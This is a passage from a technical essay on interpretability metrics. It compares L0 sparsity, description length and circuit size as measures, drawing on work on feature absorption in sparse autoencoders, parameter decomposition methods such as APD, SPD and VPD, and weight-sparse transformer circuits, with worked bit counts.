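The tree always has the higher L0, because two features are on for every bird. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its L0 as p_A + p_B|A, which would be 0.45 here, but the average number of active features is p_A + p_B, or 0.30. The tree also always has the shorter message, because its message is as long as the ideal joint code. Here it saves 0.017 bits per token, less than 2%. If each active feature also needs a separate 7-bit value, the tree's message contains 0.05 more values per token, which adds 0.35 bits, about twenty times the saving. Its message is then shorter only if the receiver can largely predict the value of "bird" from that of "animal".

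Without the tree code, description length and L0 both wrongly favor the artificial pair. The natural pair takes 1.098 bits and the artificial pair 1.008, so someone who computes the entropy feature by feature, as in the procedure for choosing an autoencoder, will prefer a dictionary with no general "animal" feature. As with A and B, a joint code removes the difference. If the sender transmits "bird" only when "animal other than a bird" is off, the artificial pair also takes 0.992 bits.

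### Absorption in language models

Autoencoders trained on language models do learn such artificial features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption: a general feature fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific feature fires instead. They first showed it on synthetic data with four known features, one with probability 0.25 and the others with 0.05. The autoencoder recovered all four when they were independent. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, the autoencoder learned a feature for "common without rare", and the vector for the rare feature became the sum of the two. This is the artificial pair from the table, with the same probabilities.

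For a test on real models, Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words, since anyone can check whether a word starts with S. They studied autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. In one autoencoder, a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" stayed off on the word "short", which had its own feature. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. That effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature, so this feature was carrying the information about the letter.

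They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. This fits the argument that pressure towards low L0 produces absorption. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only when a single other feature clearly takes over and the general feature is completely off. It also relies on thresholds they chose by inspecting examples.

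These results are evidence against judging a dictionary by L0 alone, but they do not show that description length is a better measure. When each feature is coded separately, absorption also lowers the bit count. The ranking reverses only if specific features are coded conditionally on general ones, and ordinary autoencoders have no such conditional structure.

Making the dictionary narrower can shorten the description, but it can also make a feature mix concepts. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes an autoencoder with a single feature, trained on a common concept and a rarer one that occurs only when the common one does. The feature became a mixture of the two. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because adding some of the rarer concept doesn't make the feature fire more often.

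A sparsity penalty can also merge several specific concepts into a general one. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider concepts such as fruits, whose vectors share one direction but each have a separate component of length α. If k fruits are active, k separate features incur a penalty of λk and leave no error, while one "fruit" feature incurs a penalty of λ and leaves a squared error of α²k. The single feature has the lower total loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), which is 0.5 for two fruits and α = 0.5. In autoencoders for the small language model Pythia-160m, a measure of how much a family of concepts shares one direction followed the predicted ordering, with correlations of −0.605 and −0.914 at two layers. Zhang and colleagues developed this measure after their preregistered one turned out to depend mostly on family size, but they finalized it before testing it on new families.

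### Nested dictionaries

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent absorption by changing the training. They nested the dictionaries, so that the first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The early features therefore have to cover general concepts fully, because later features are not available to fill the gaps. Bussmann and colleagues trained these autoencoders on 500 million tokens, using activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with six other designs.

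At an L0 of 40, the nested autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. It needed one feature per first letter on average, while the ordinary one needed three. Its reconstructions explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%), and training took about 50% longer. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, the nested design kept or improved its scores on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse.

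Bussmann and colleagues do not report description lengths, but the bound gives both autoencoders the same description length, 40 × (7 + 16) = 920 bits per token. The nested autoencoder leaves more error. Correcting the extra error takes about 115 more bits per token if it is spread evenly over the 2,304 activations Gemma-2-2B has at each layer. Description length would therefore favor the ordinary autoencoder, as does comparing L0 against error, even though the ordinary one has nearly ten times as much absorption. A code that exploited the relations between general and specific features could reverse this, but it would have to save about 3 of the 16 bits needed to identify each active feature. No one seems to have measured whether such a code would save that much.

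Such a code also requires a way to tell which features belong together. The usual test is that the specific feature fires only when the general one does, but *Tree SAE* (2026), which builds hierarchies into the autoencoder, reports that this is not enough, because features that fire very often pass the test as parents of many unrelated features. A conditional code would still save bits on such a pair, so a shorter message doesn't establish that the hierarchy makes sense.

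Some of the evidence for nested dictionaries is weaker than it first appeared. Bussmann and colleagues also report large gains on two tests of whether features isolate single concepts, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal. But Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that scores on both tests can fall as an autoencoder trains, so an untrained autoencoder could score higher than a trained one. He did not examine the absorption measure, so his findings don't cast doubt on the difference between 0.05 and 0.49.

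The clearest measured disagreement between description length and sparsity comes from images, where the block-structured autoencoders of Fel and colleagues took fewer bits than ordinary ones at equal error. L0 counts every active dimension in a block, so it doesn't reflect the bits saved by identifying the block once instead of identifying each dimension separately.

### When L0 is set too low

L0 has another problem that description length shares. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created synthetic data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. They trained autoencoders with 50 features each and an L0 of 5, 11 or 18. The autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. The one with an L0 of 18 still learned many of them correctly, but every feature in the one with an L0 of 5 was a mixture of several true ones.

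The autoencoder with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an autoencoder from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5, its error was 4.88. On a plot of L0 against error, the dictionary of mixtures therefore looks better than the true one. The bound gives both messages the same length, since L0 and D are the same. At a tolerance of 2.73, the true features would need a higher L0 and hence a longer message, so description length would also select the mixtures. A tolerance close to zero would exclude the mixtures, but the result would then depend on setting the tolerance correctly.

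Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that choosing by description length requires candidates with nearly equal error. At a fixed width, error depends mainly on L0, so the method cannot choose between values of L0, and that choice is already made when someone sets the error tolerance.

They also trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and tested each on more than 100 classification tasks, using only a few features at a time. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, while many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100. At 7 bits per value, going from 100 to 200 doubles the message from 2,200 to 4,400 bits per token. The best L0 may depend on the task, though. In *A is for Absorption*, the features for first letters in Gemma-2-2B were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer.

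### The case for counting active features

Even so, L0 is worth keeping because it takes a single count per token and needs no decisions about rounding, probabilities or which features to code together. To estimate the entropy of a dictionary with 25,000 features and 128 possible values each, you need more than three million probabilities, many for rare events. The choice between reasonable codes can also reverse a ranking, as it does for "animal" and "bird".

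Sparsity is also easier to train for, because researchers can build a differentiable L1 penalty or a TopK limit into training, whereas Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length only to rank trained autoencoders. Some evidence suggests that a sparsity penalty can even produce a suitable L0 by itself. In the synthetic experiment with 11 active features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a separate threshold for each feature, stayed close to an L0 of 11 over a wide range of penalties.

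Reconstruction error, the other axis of the usual plot, is at least a stable measurement. In his audit, Chanin tracked many scores during training, and reconstruction error separated the autoencoders most clearly. When he varied a single setting of nested autoencoders, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. But an autoencoder can lower its error without learning the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a type that did this on synthetic data by fitting noise from overlapping features.

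L0 still involves a choice of code, because counting active features amounts to using the same number of bits for each, whatever the dictionary's width. This approximation is reasonable when the width is fixed, and the bound relies on it too.

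## How many bits does it take to describe the parameters a network uses?

Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations, which are the numbers it computes, but Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that reading activations does not immediately explain the computations that produced them. Methods that describe activations also replace a network's layers with simpler functions of a different form. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to know which parameters to edit in order to change a behaviour, or how the network will act on other kinds of text. Some researchers therefore try to describe the parameters instead. Their descriptions can be shorter than the network only if the network leaves most of its parameters unused on any one input.

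### Splitting the weights into parts

Most parameters are weights, which are the entries of the matrices that multiply the activations. The simplest matrices have rank one, meaning each is the product of a column vector u and a row vector vᵀ. Such a matrix outputs u multiplied by how far the activations point along v. With v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 3), the activations (2, 5) give the output (0, 6). The activations (0, 5) are at right angles to v, so the output is zero and removing the matrix makes no difference for that input.

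Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of simple parts, few of which matter on any one input. For a single matrix W,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

The matrix may have more parts than rows or columns, because a network can learn more computations than it has dimensions if it uses only a few at a time.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the approach with three requirements:

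- Faithfulness: the parts add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few parts as possible on any given input.
- Simplicity: each part uses as little machinery as possible, meaning few ranks and few layers.

For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Changing these weights changes the output on inputs that need the fact, but setting them to zero on any other input would leave the output the same.

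### Turning the requirements into bits

Braun and colleagues first assume that every part has rank one. For each input, the sender reports how much each part contributes to the output, at α bits per number. Reporting all C parts takes Cα bits. If only L0 of them contribute, it is shorter to name those:

L0 (α + log₂ C).

This is the same bound as for sparse autoencoders, with parts in place of features. With 10,000 parts and 7 bits per number, describing the 200 parts an input uses takes about 4,060 bits, compared with 70,000 bits to list a number for every part.

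As with blocks of features, naming parts that always occur together as one group saves bits, so Braun and colleagues allow components made of several rank-one pieces, possibly in different layers. The length for one input is then

Σ (log₂ C + α · rank), summed over the active components.

The log₂ C term rewards using few components (minimality), and the α term rewards components of low rank (simplicity). If α is zero, the description is shortest when everything is merged into one component, the network itself, whereas if α is very large, every component has rank one. The choice of α, like the choice of tolerance, is therefore a choice about how fine the explanation should be.

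This formula doesn't ensure faithfulness, so Braun and colleagues add a separate loss, the squared difference between the weights and the sum of the components. The formula also omits the bits needed to describe the components themselves, just as an autoencoder's description length usually omits the bits needed to describe its decoder.

Rank and L0 both change in jumps, so training needs a substitute for each. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), the method in the same paper, uses gradients to estimate each component's effect on the output, keeps the k components with the largest effects, and trains them to reproduce the output. It penalizes each component's singular values as a substitute for penalizing its rank. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small error. On a fourth, which the researchers had built by hand, small changes in the settings led to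 very different results, and they describe the decomposition they show as cherry-picked. Each component is also as large as the whole network, so 10,000 components for a network with 28 million weights would contain 280 billion numbers.

### Switching off parts as a test of error

A few parts can reproduce a network's output without reflecting how the network works. Suppose the network uses a weight of 2 on texts about cats and on texts about dogs. One could write the weight as 2 + 2 − 2, with a cat part, a dog part and a leftover. The parts add up to the weight, and the cat part or the dog part alone gives the right value on each text, but the network has no separate cat and dog parts.

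A stricter definition of an unused part fixes this. The dog part is unused on a cat text only if the output stays the same under every combination of ablations of the dog part and the leftover, where ablating a part means switching it off fully or partly. Here the effective weight is 2 + 2r₁ − 2r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the remaining strengths of the dog part and the leftover, each between 0 and 1. The weight can be anything from 0 to 4, so the decomposition fails.

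In general, each part gets a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input, and ablation may scale the part by any factor

m = g + (1 − g) r, with r between 0 and 1.

A part with g = 1 always stays on, and a part with g = 0 can have any strength. The unexplained error is the change in the output under these ablations. The test assumes that mechanisms add up linearly in the weights. Braun and colleagues found this approximately true of their toy networks and regard whether it holds for other networks as an empirical question.

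Because trying every combination is impossible, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) draw r at random in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD). In the example, this gives a typical error of about 0.8 in the weight, which is enough for training to reject the false split. SPD uses only rank-one parts within single matrices, so simplicity is built in and each part takes little memory. A small learned function predicts g for each part, and a penalty pushes g towards zero. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's main toy models, and in two harder ones that were nearly impossible to decompose correctly with APD. The researchers did not test it on a language model.

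### The five losses of VPD

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) scaled the method up to a small language model and called the result adVersarial Parameter Decomposition, or VPD. A separate transformer reads the network's activations and predicts the importance g of every part on every token. Training then combines five losses:

1. Leftover loss. The difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts counts as an extra part with g = 0, so the network has to work without it. A squared-error penalty keeps it small.
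2. Minimality loss. This is the sum of |g|^p over all parts, averaged over tokens. During training p falls from 2 to 0.4, which brings the sum closer to a count of the important parts.
3. Random ablation loss. The parts get random strengths r, and the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original network's predictions and the ablated network's. KL divergence is the extra message length needed to encode outcomes with the wrong probabilities.
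4. Adversarial ablation loss. An optimizer searches for the strengths r that make this divergence as large as possible, and the parts train against what it finds.
5. Frequency loss. Parts that are important on many tokens cost more per use than rare ones.

Training uses an adversary because random ablation can miss the worst cases. In the cat and dog example, the typical error under random ablation is 0.8, but the worst error is 2. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversarial loss, an adversary could find ablations that made the decomposition's predictions worse than random.

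An unrestricted adversary would be too strict, though. When a network fits many computations into few dimensions, the unused ones interfere slightly with its output. Suppose 10,000 unused parts each shift the output by a tiny amount ε, half of them up and half down. Switching each on or off at random typically shifts the output by about 50ε. An adversary that keeps only the upward ones shifts it by 5,000ε, a hundred times as much. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same strengths for a whole batch of texts, so that it finds systematic faults instead of exploiting the noise on individual texts.

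All five losses have weights that the researchers chose, so their sum is not a message length. At the end of training, the minimality and frequency losses together added about 0.22 to the total, for an average of 205 important parts per token. That is about 0.0011 per part, or 0.0016 bits, since the divergence is measured in nats, which are 1.44 bits each. Naming one of the roughly 10,000 parts in use takes 13.3 bits, more than 8,000 times as much. Guessing the next token uniformly from the vocabulary of 50,277 takes 15.6 bits, and the full network takes 3.9 on average, so the network saves less than 12 bits per token. If the total were a literal sum of bits, naming even one part would take more bits than the whole network saves.

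### Why frequent parts cost more

The minimality loss cannot separate two unrelated computations that share a rank-one part, because splitting them would not lower the count of important parts. Whenever the shared part was important, at least one of the separate parts would be too. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in some parts, which seemed to have two unrelated roles depending on whether the activations pointed along v or in the opposite direction.

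If a part is important on s tokens of a batch, the frequency loss adds a penalty proportional to

s log₂(1 + s).

Two parts that are each important on s/2 tokens have a total description length of about s (log₂ s − 1), so separating them shortens the description by one unit per use.

The justification comes from the precision needed to write down a part. Rounding its numbers to b bits shifts the weights by an amount δ proportional to 2^(−b). Bushnaq and colleagues assume that the shift does no harm where the part is unimportant, and that it adds an error proportional to δⁿ on each of the s tokens where the part is important. To keep the total error below a fixed level,

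b > (1/n) log₂ s + a constant.

With n = 2, a part that the network uses four times as often needs one more bit per number. If the sender transmits the part every time the network uses it, the total number of bits grows as s log₂ s.

The argument depends on transmitting the part every time. If the sender instead transmitted a dictionary of parts once, each part would take about (1/n) log₂ s bits per number only once, and two parts would take more bits than one. Naming the parts also takes fewer bits if they are kept together. With a code fitted to their frequencies, recording whether a part is on takes 1 bit per token if it is on half the time, but 1.62 bits for two independent parts that are each on a quarter of the time. The frequency loss therefore suits a reader who studies one input at a time. It would also reward the false split into cat and dog parts, which only the ablation losses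 rule out. Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the formula largely by experiment and are not confident it is the best choice.

### Grouping parts by description length

VPD's parts each lie in a single matrix, but a mechanism may span several. To find these larger components, Bushnaq and colleagues group the parts so as to minimise

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ),

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ the number of tokens on which at least one part of group i is important, and rᵢ the number of parts in it. The formula has the same form as APD's, but α now has a different meaning. They imagine two kinds of receiver. One receives descriptions for a whole dataset, so the sender transmits the dictionary once and then only names groups, at log₂ k bits each. The other receives the description of a single input and needs the actual numbers in every important part. α determines how much the second receiver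 counts.

The algorithm starts with every part in its own group. It repeatedly merges pairs until only one group is left, strongly favouring the merges that shorten the description most but with some randomness to avoid dead ends. The researchers then go back to the point where merging stopped shortening the description.

For two parts that are important equally often, merging pays if

α < (q / (1 − q)) · (log₂ k) / 2,

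where q is the share of one part's tokens on which the other is important too. With 10,000 groups, parts that coincide half the time merge if α is below 6.6, and parts that coincide 90% of the time merge if α is below 60. If α were the literal length of a part, it would be much larger. A rank-one part of an attention matrix in their model has 1,536 numbers, or 10,752 bits at 7 bits each, and such parts would merge only if they coincided on more than 99.9% of tokens. α is therefore better understood as a preference than as a length.

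Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because the individual parts were already fairly interpretable. Their method also groups parts only if they are important on the same token, so it would miss a mechanism whose parts act at different positions in the text.

### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. The model has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings, the tables that convert between tokens and activations. They decomposed its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one parts. Only 9,972 parts stayed in use, and on average 205 of those, or 2.1%, were important on any one token.

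The table shows the prediction loss when the parts replace the original weights. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original network had used when it had the same loss.

| What runs on each token | Cross-entropy loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
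| Only parts with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the 205 important parts raises the loss by 0.23 nats (0.33 bits) per token, which leaves the network about as good as the original was after 12% of its training. The researchers know of only one comparable figure, 10% for a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, and they caution that comparisons between models are imprecise.

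The length of this description depends on what the receiver already has. For a receiver who has the dictionary, naming the important parts takes at most about 1,440 bits per token, the entropy if all parts are equally frequent. A receiver without the dictionary needs the parts themselves, which contain between 315,000 and 787,000 numbers per token, depending on which matrices they belong to. That is 1% to 3% of the 28 million weights. The whole dictionary of parts in use has between 15 and 38 million numbers, so it is not clearly shorter than the weights it describes. Neither description includes the transformer that predicts which parts are important, which a receiver would need to predict the parts a new text will use. By its published dimensions, that transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the network.

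Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input. They replaced the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, with each method's sparse reconstructions. At the same sparsity, VPD increased the model's loss less than transcoders did, whether sparsity was measured by active parts per matrix, active parts per layer or active parameters.

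The comparison favours VPD, because it trains on the model's final output while transcoders normally train on each layer's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer did better overall. When every transcoder received the original network's activations, the best ones with 16 active features raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. When the same kind of transcoder received activations that included the errors of earlier replacements, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in both settings and when the researchers replaced one layer at a time. This suggests that the transcoders had learned to exploit their training conditions, whereas VPD's parts stay closer to what the layers do.

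VPD's robustness to adversarial ablation is limited. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Uniform guessing would give at most 10.8, so with enough search an adversary can make the model worse than uniform guessing by switching off supposedly unimportant parts.

This robustness matters for combining explanations. If one set of parts explains the network on one text and another set explains it on a second text, switching on both sets should still work for both texts. Otherwise the short descriptions of single inputs cannot be combined into a description of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest testing the ablations people would realistically perform when studying or editing a model. In a post announcing the paper, they add that adversarial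 ablation seemed important for finding which parts mattered to particular outputs, and that this casts some doubt on the faithfulness of certain subnetworks.

The evidence on feature splitting is better, though one piece of it is weak. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available parts. By a stricter count, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly every feature they were given. The number stayed stable because unused parts must be removable in any combination, and extra specialised parts would disturb the output when switched on.

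They also checked how often a part in a small decomposition had more than one close match in a larger one. This happened for 2.7% of VPD's parts and 57% of the features in a per-layer transcoder. But they counted a match only if the cosine similarity between output vectors, which is 1 for identical directions, exceeded 0.5. Between VPD runs that differed only in their random seed, the best match had an average similarity of 0.48, so many parts may have had no match at all, let alone two. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81 per layer. VPD seems to find a stable number of parts, but not the same parts each time. The researchers think this may be because one network has many equally good decompositions.

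### Parameters and computation

Bushnaq and colleagues use all these lengths as a proxy for the length of the computation, but the proxy can be inaccurate. A rank-one part of an MLP's input matrix can feed a single neuron or all 3,072 of them, and the objective penalizes both equally, although the second may be much harder to understand. The frequency loss corrects one case in which rank fails to measure simplicity, and they expect there may be others.

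The parts also interact. The 205 parts important on a token form 20,910 pairs, and the network's nonlinear functions can combine their effects in ways that a list of the parts doesn't show. Bushnaq and colleagues use gradients to trace how information flows between parts, but say that this does not yet explain the computation. Their preliminary analysis suggests that the interactions are simpler than the worst case, but it is far from conclusive.

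A LessWrong commenter on the paper argued that the method would also have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the network used all of them on every token. This is because the objective finds structure through differences in which parts each input needs. In the second layer of the decomposed model, the two parts that together direct attention to recent tokens are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Any other computation the network used that often would give the method almost no variation to use.

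## Does the size of the smallest working circuit measure interpretability?

Knowing which 205 parts of a network matter on a token, as in Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition, doesn't tell you how those parts work together. To follow a computation from start to finish, researchers usually look for a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that suffices for a given task. If the circuit has only a handful of connections, a person can draw it on one page and trace it from input to output. The size of the smallest working circuit is therefore another candidate measure of interpretability.

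In an ordinary network nearly every weight is nonzero, so even a simple task tends to involve many connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights are zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. The number of nonzero weights is the network's L0. Each neuron in such a network can read from and write to only a few residual channels, which are the numbers that layers pass to one another.

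### From a task to an edge count

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

They describe a circuit as nodes joined by edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single place where a layer reads or writes a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to one residual channel forms a circuit with 3 nodes and 2 edges.

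To find the circuit for a task, they attach an on/off switch to every node and train the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text, which is called mean ablation. They then adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, the loss a model would get if it always gave the right token a probability of 86%. The target loss serves as a tolerance, and the edge count stands in for the length of the explanation.

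The final score is the geometric mean of the edge counts over all 20 tasks. Circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100. Halving either circuit lowers the mean to about 71, although this removes 5 edges in one case and 500 in the other. The score therefore reflects proportional changes, unlike the length of a message, which removing 500 edges would shorten a hundred times as much as removing 5.

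### Circuits small enough to draw

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predict ordinary code about equally well. At any given target loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. When the researchers ablated only the circuit's nodes, performance on the tasks collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

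The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening quote. The first is positive for both kinds of quote, so it marks where the quote is. The second is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, so it records the type. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which quote the model predicts. The two neurons and the two attention channels involved have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit.

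Another circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. The model has a channel that detects open brackets, and an attention head averages this channel over all the tokens so far. A second head compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the channel is 1 on an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. A flat list of 10 tokens has one open bracket and an average of 0.1, while a nested list of 10 tokens has two and an average of 0.2, so the model gets both right. But a nested list of 40 tokens has an average of 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat one.

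Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists, and the full, unpruned model did. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when a comment before the list contained an unmatched open bracket. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. The successful prediction is better evidence than a low task loss, because it concerned new inputs and the researchers tested it on the whole network.

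The researchers' description of this circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but they reached it partly by hand. They spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied closely, and chose those three because they looked simple. In the bracket circuit, they removed some redundant components and rescaled others to compensate. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the components they left out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

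### The trade-off with capability

Making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions on ordinary code. Gao and colleagues plot this tradeoff and call the best available combinations the capability-interpretability frontier. Changing L0, the number of nonzero weights, moves a model along the frontier. Enlarging the model while keeping L0 fixed improves the frontier, giving both better predictions and smaller circuits. Longer training also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

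However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and the nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues had not been able to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. A year later, Barez and colleagues still describe this limit as a challenge, and no larger weight-sparse model with comparably small circuits seems to have appeared.

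Later progress has come without changing how models are trained. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) take a weight matrix W from a trained dense model and approximate it by a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so its edges can be counted as in a weight-sparse model. They did this with models of up to 27 billion parameters. Among replacements that matched the original model's loss equally well, theirs generally needed fewer edges than transcoders or a variant of Bushnaq and colleagues' method to reach the same level of sufficiency or necessity.

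In the larger models, though, they replaced only one matrix at a time, so the edges describe one step of the computation. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices together only in the small version of GPT-2, after training the nonzero values further.

### Converting edges to bits

Suppose the receiver knows the layout of a network but none of its weights. As with an active feature in a sparse autoencoder, each edge takes log₂ N + B bits, where N is now the number of possible weights. The order in which the sender lists the edges doesn't matter, and a good code can use this to save log₂(L0!) bits. The total for L0 edges is

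L0 (log₂ N + B) − log₂(L0!).

The table applies this to two circuits for the same task at the same tolerance, with B = 7. The wide model has eight times as many channels and neurons as the narrow one, so it has 64 times as many possible weights.

| | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Possible weights | 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | 2²⁶ (about 67 million) |
| Edges in the circuit | 100 | 90 |
| Bits per edge | 27 | 33 |
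| Total, with edges listed in order | 2,700 | 2,970 |
| Total, after the saving for order | 2,175 | 2,511 |

The wide model's circuit has 10% fewer edges but takes 15% more bits to describe. It would need 77 edges or fewer for its description to be shorter.

The result changes if the receiver already has both networks and only needs to know which edges to look at, because the sender can then choose among the nonzero weights alone. If both models have 65,536 nonzero weights, naming an edge takes 16 bits in either, and the circuit with fewer edges always has the shorter description. Edge counts are therefore a fair guide to description length when L0 is fixed and the receiver already has the network, as when Gao and colleagues widen their models.

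Widening the model lengthens the description of the whole network, even though it shortens the descriptions of its circuits. With L0 fixed, each doubling of the width adds 2 bits per nonzero weight, because there are four times as many places to put each one. Gao and colleagues use this count to explain why the larger model is more expressive.

The 16-fold gap between sparse and dense models also shrinks when one counts bits instead of edges. In a dense model, every possible edge between two layers of nodes is present, so a receiver who knows the nodes also knows the edges. Suppose a sparse circuit has 40 edges, and its dense counterpart has 640 edges that join 20 nodes to 32 others. The sparse circuit takes 40 × 33 = 1,320 bits before any saving for order. The dense one takes 640 × 7 = 4,480 bits for the values and, at about 12 bits per node, 624 bits to name the nodes, for a total about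 four times that of the sparse circuit.

Mean ablation also adds to the message, because the nodes outside the circuit still contribute constants to the nodes inside it, and the receiver needs these constants to run the circuit. At 7 bits each, the constants for the 12 nodes of the string circuit add at most about 84 bits, compared with about 300 bits for its 9 edges if N is 2²⁶.

Other papers measure circuit size in different units, which makes the sizes hard to compare. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 neurons per layer to be active on each token. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability the model gave to its prediction on a single prompt. The string circuit also has 12 nodes, but the weights of this model are dense, so each neuron has 256 weights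 coming in and 256 going out. The 12 neurons have 6,144 weights in total, which take about 43,000 bits at 7 bits each.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that the MLP neurons of language models are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as the features of sparse autoencoders. The same caution applies here, because a circuit in a dense model can have few neurons and still have very many edges.

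Neither the number of edges nor the number of neurons reflects how complicated a node's values are. An explanation of a node that is only ever on or off needs to say only when it is on, but if the node's strength matters, the explanation has to cover that too. The bracket circuit, for example, has a node with three meaningful values, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. Gao and colleagues forced every node in their circuits to take one of two values and measured how much the task loss rose. Among models of the same total size, the loss generally rose less in those with more nonzero weights, which have larger circuits. The results are noisy, but they suggest that sparser weights can shorten the list of edges while making each node harder to describe.

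### What the search can invent

The measured size of a circuit depends on the search that found it. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits with learned switches than by keeping the nodes with the largest estimated effect on the loss, but they still had to remove unnecessary nodes by hand. The measured size is therefore an upper bound on the size of the smallest working circuit. This is a problem because a small circuit can pass the test without being part of the network's computation.

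*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the size of the smallest working circuit measures interpretability. Drori trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and measured circuit size in nodes. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

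Drori then invented a nonsense task. In the normal version, the model completes a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right answer is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which a good language model would not predict. A pruned circuit of about 30 nodes still solved the nonsense task with a loss below 0.05. The normal task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was only slightly harder.

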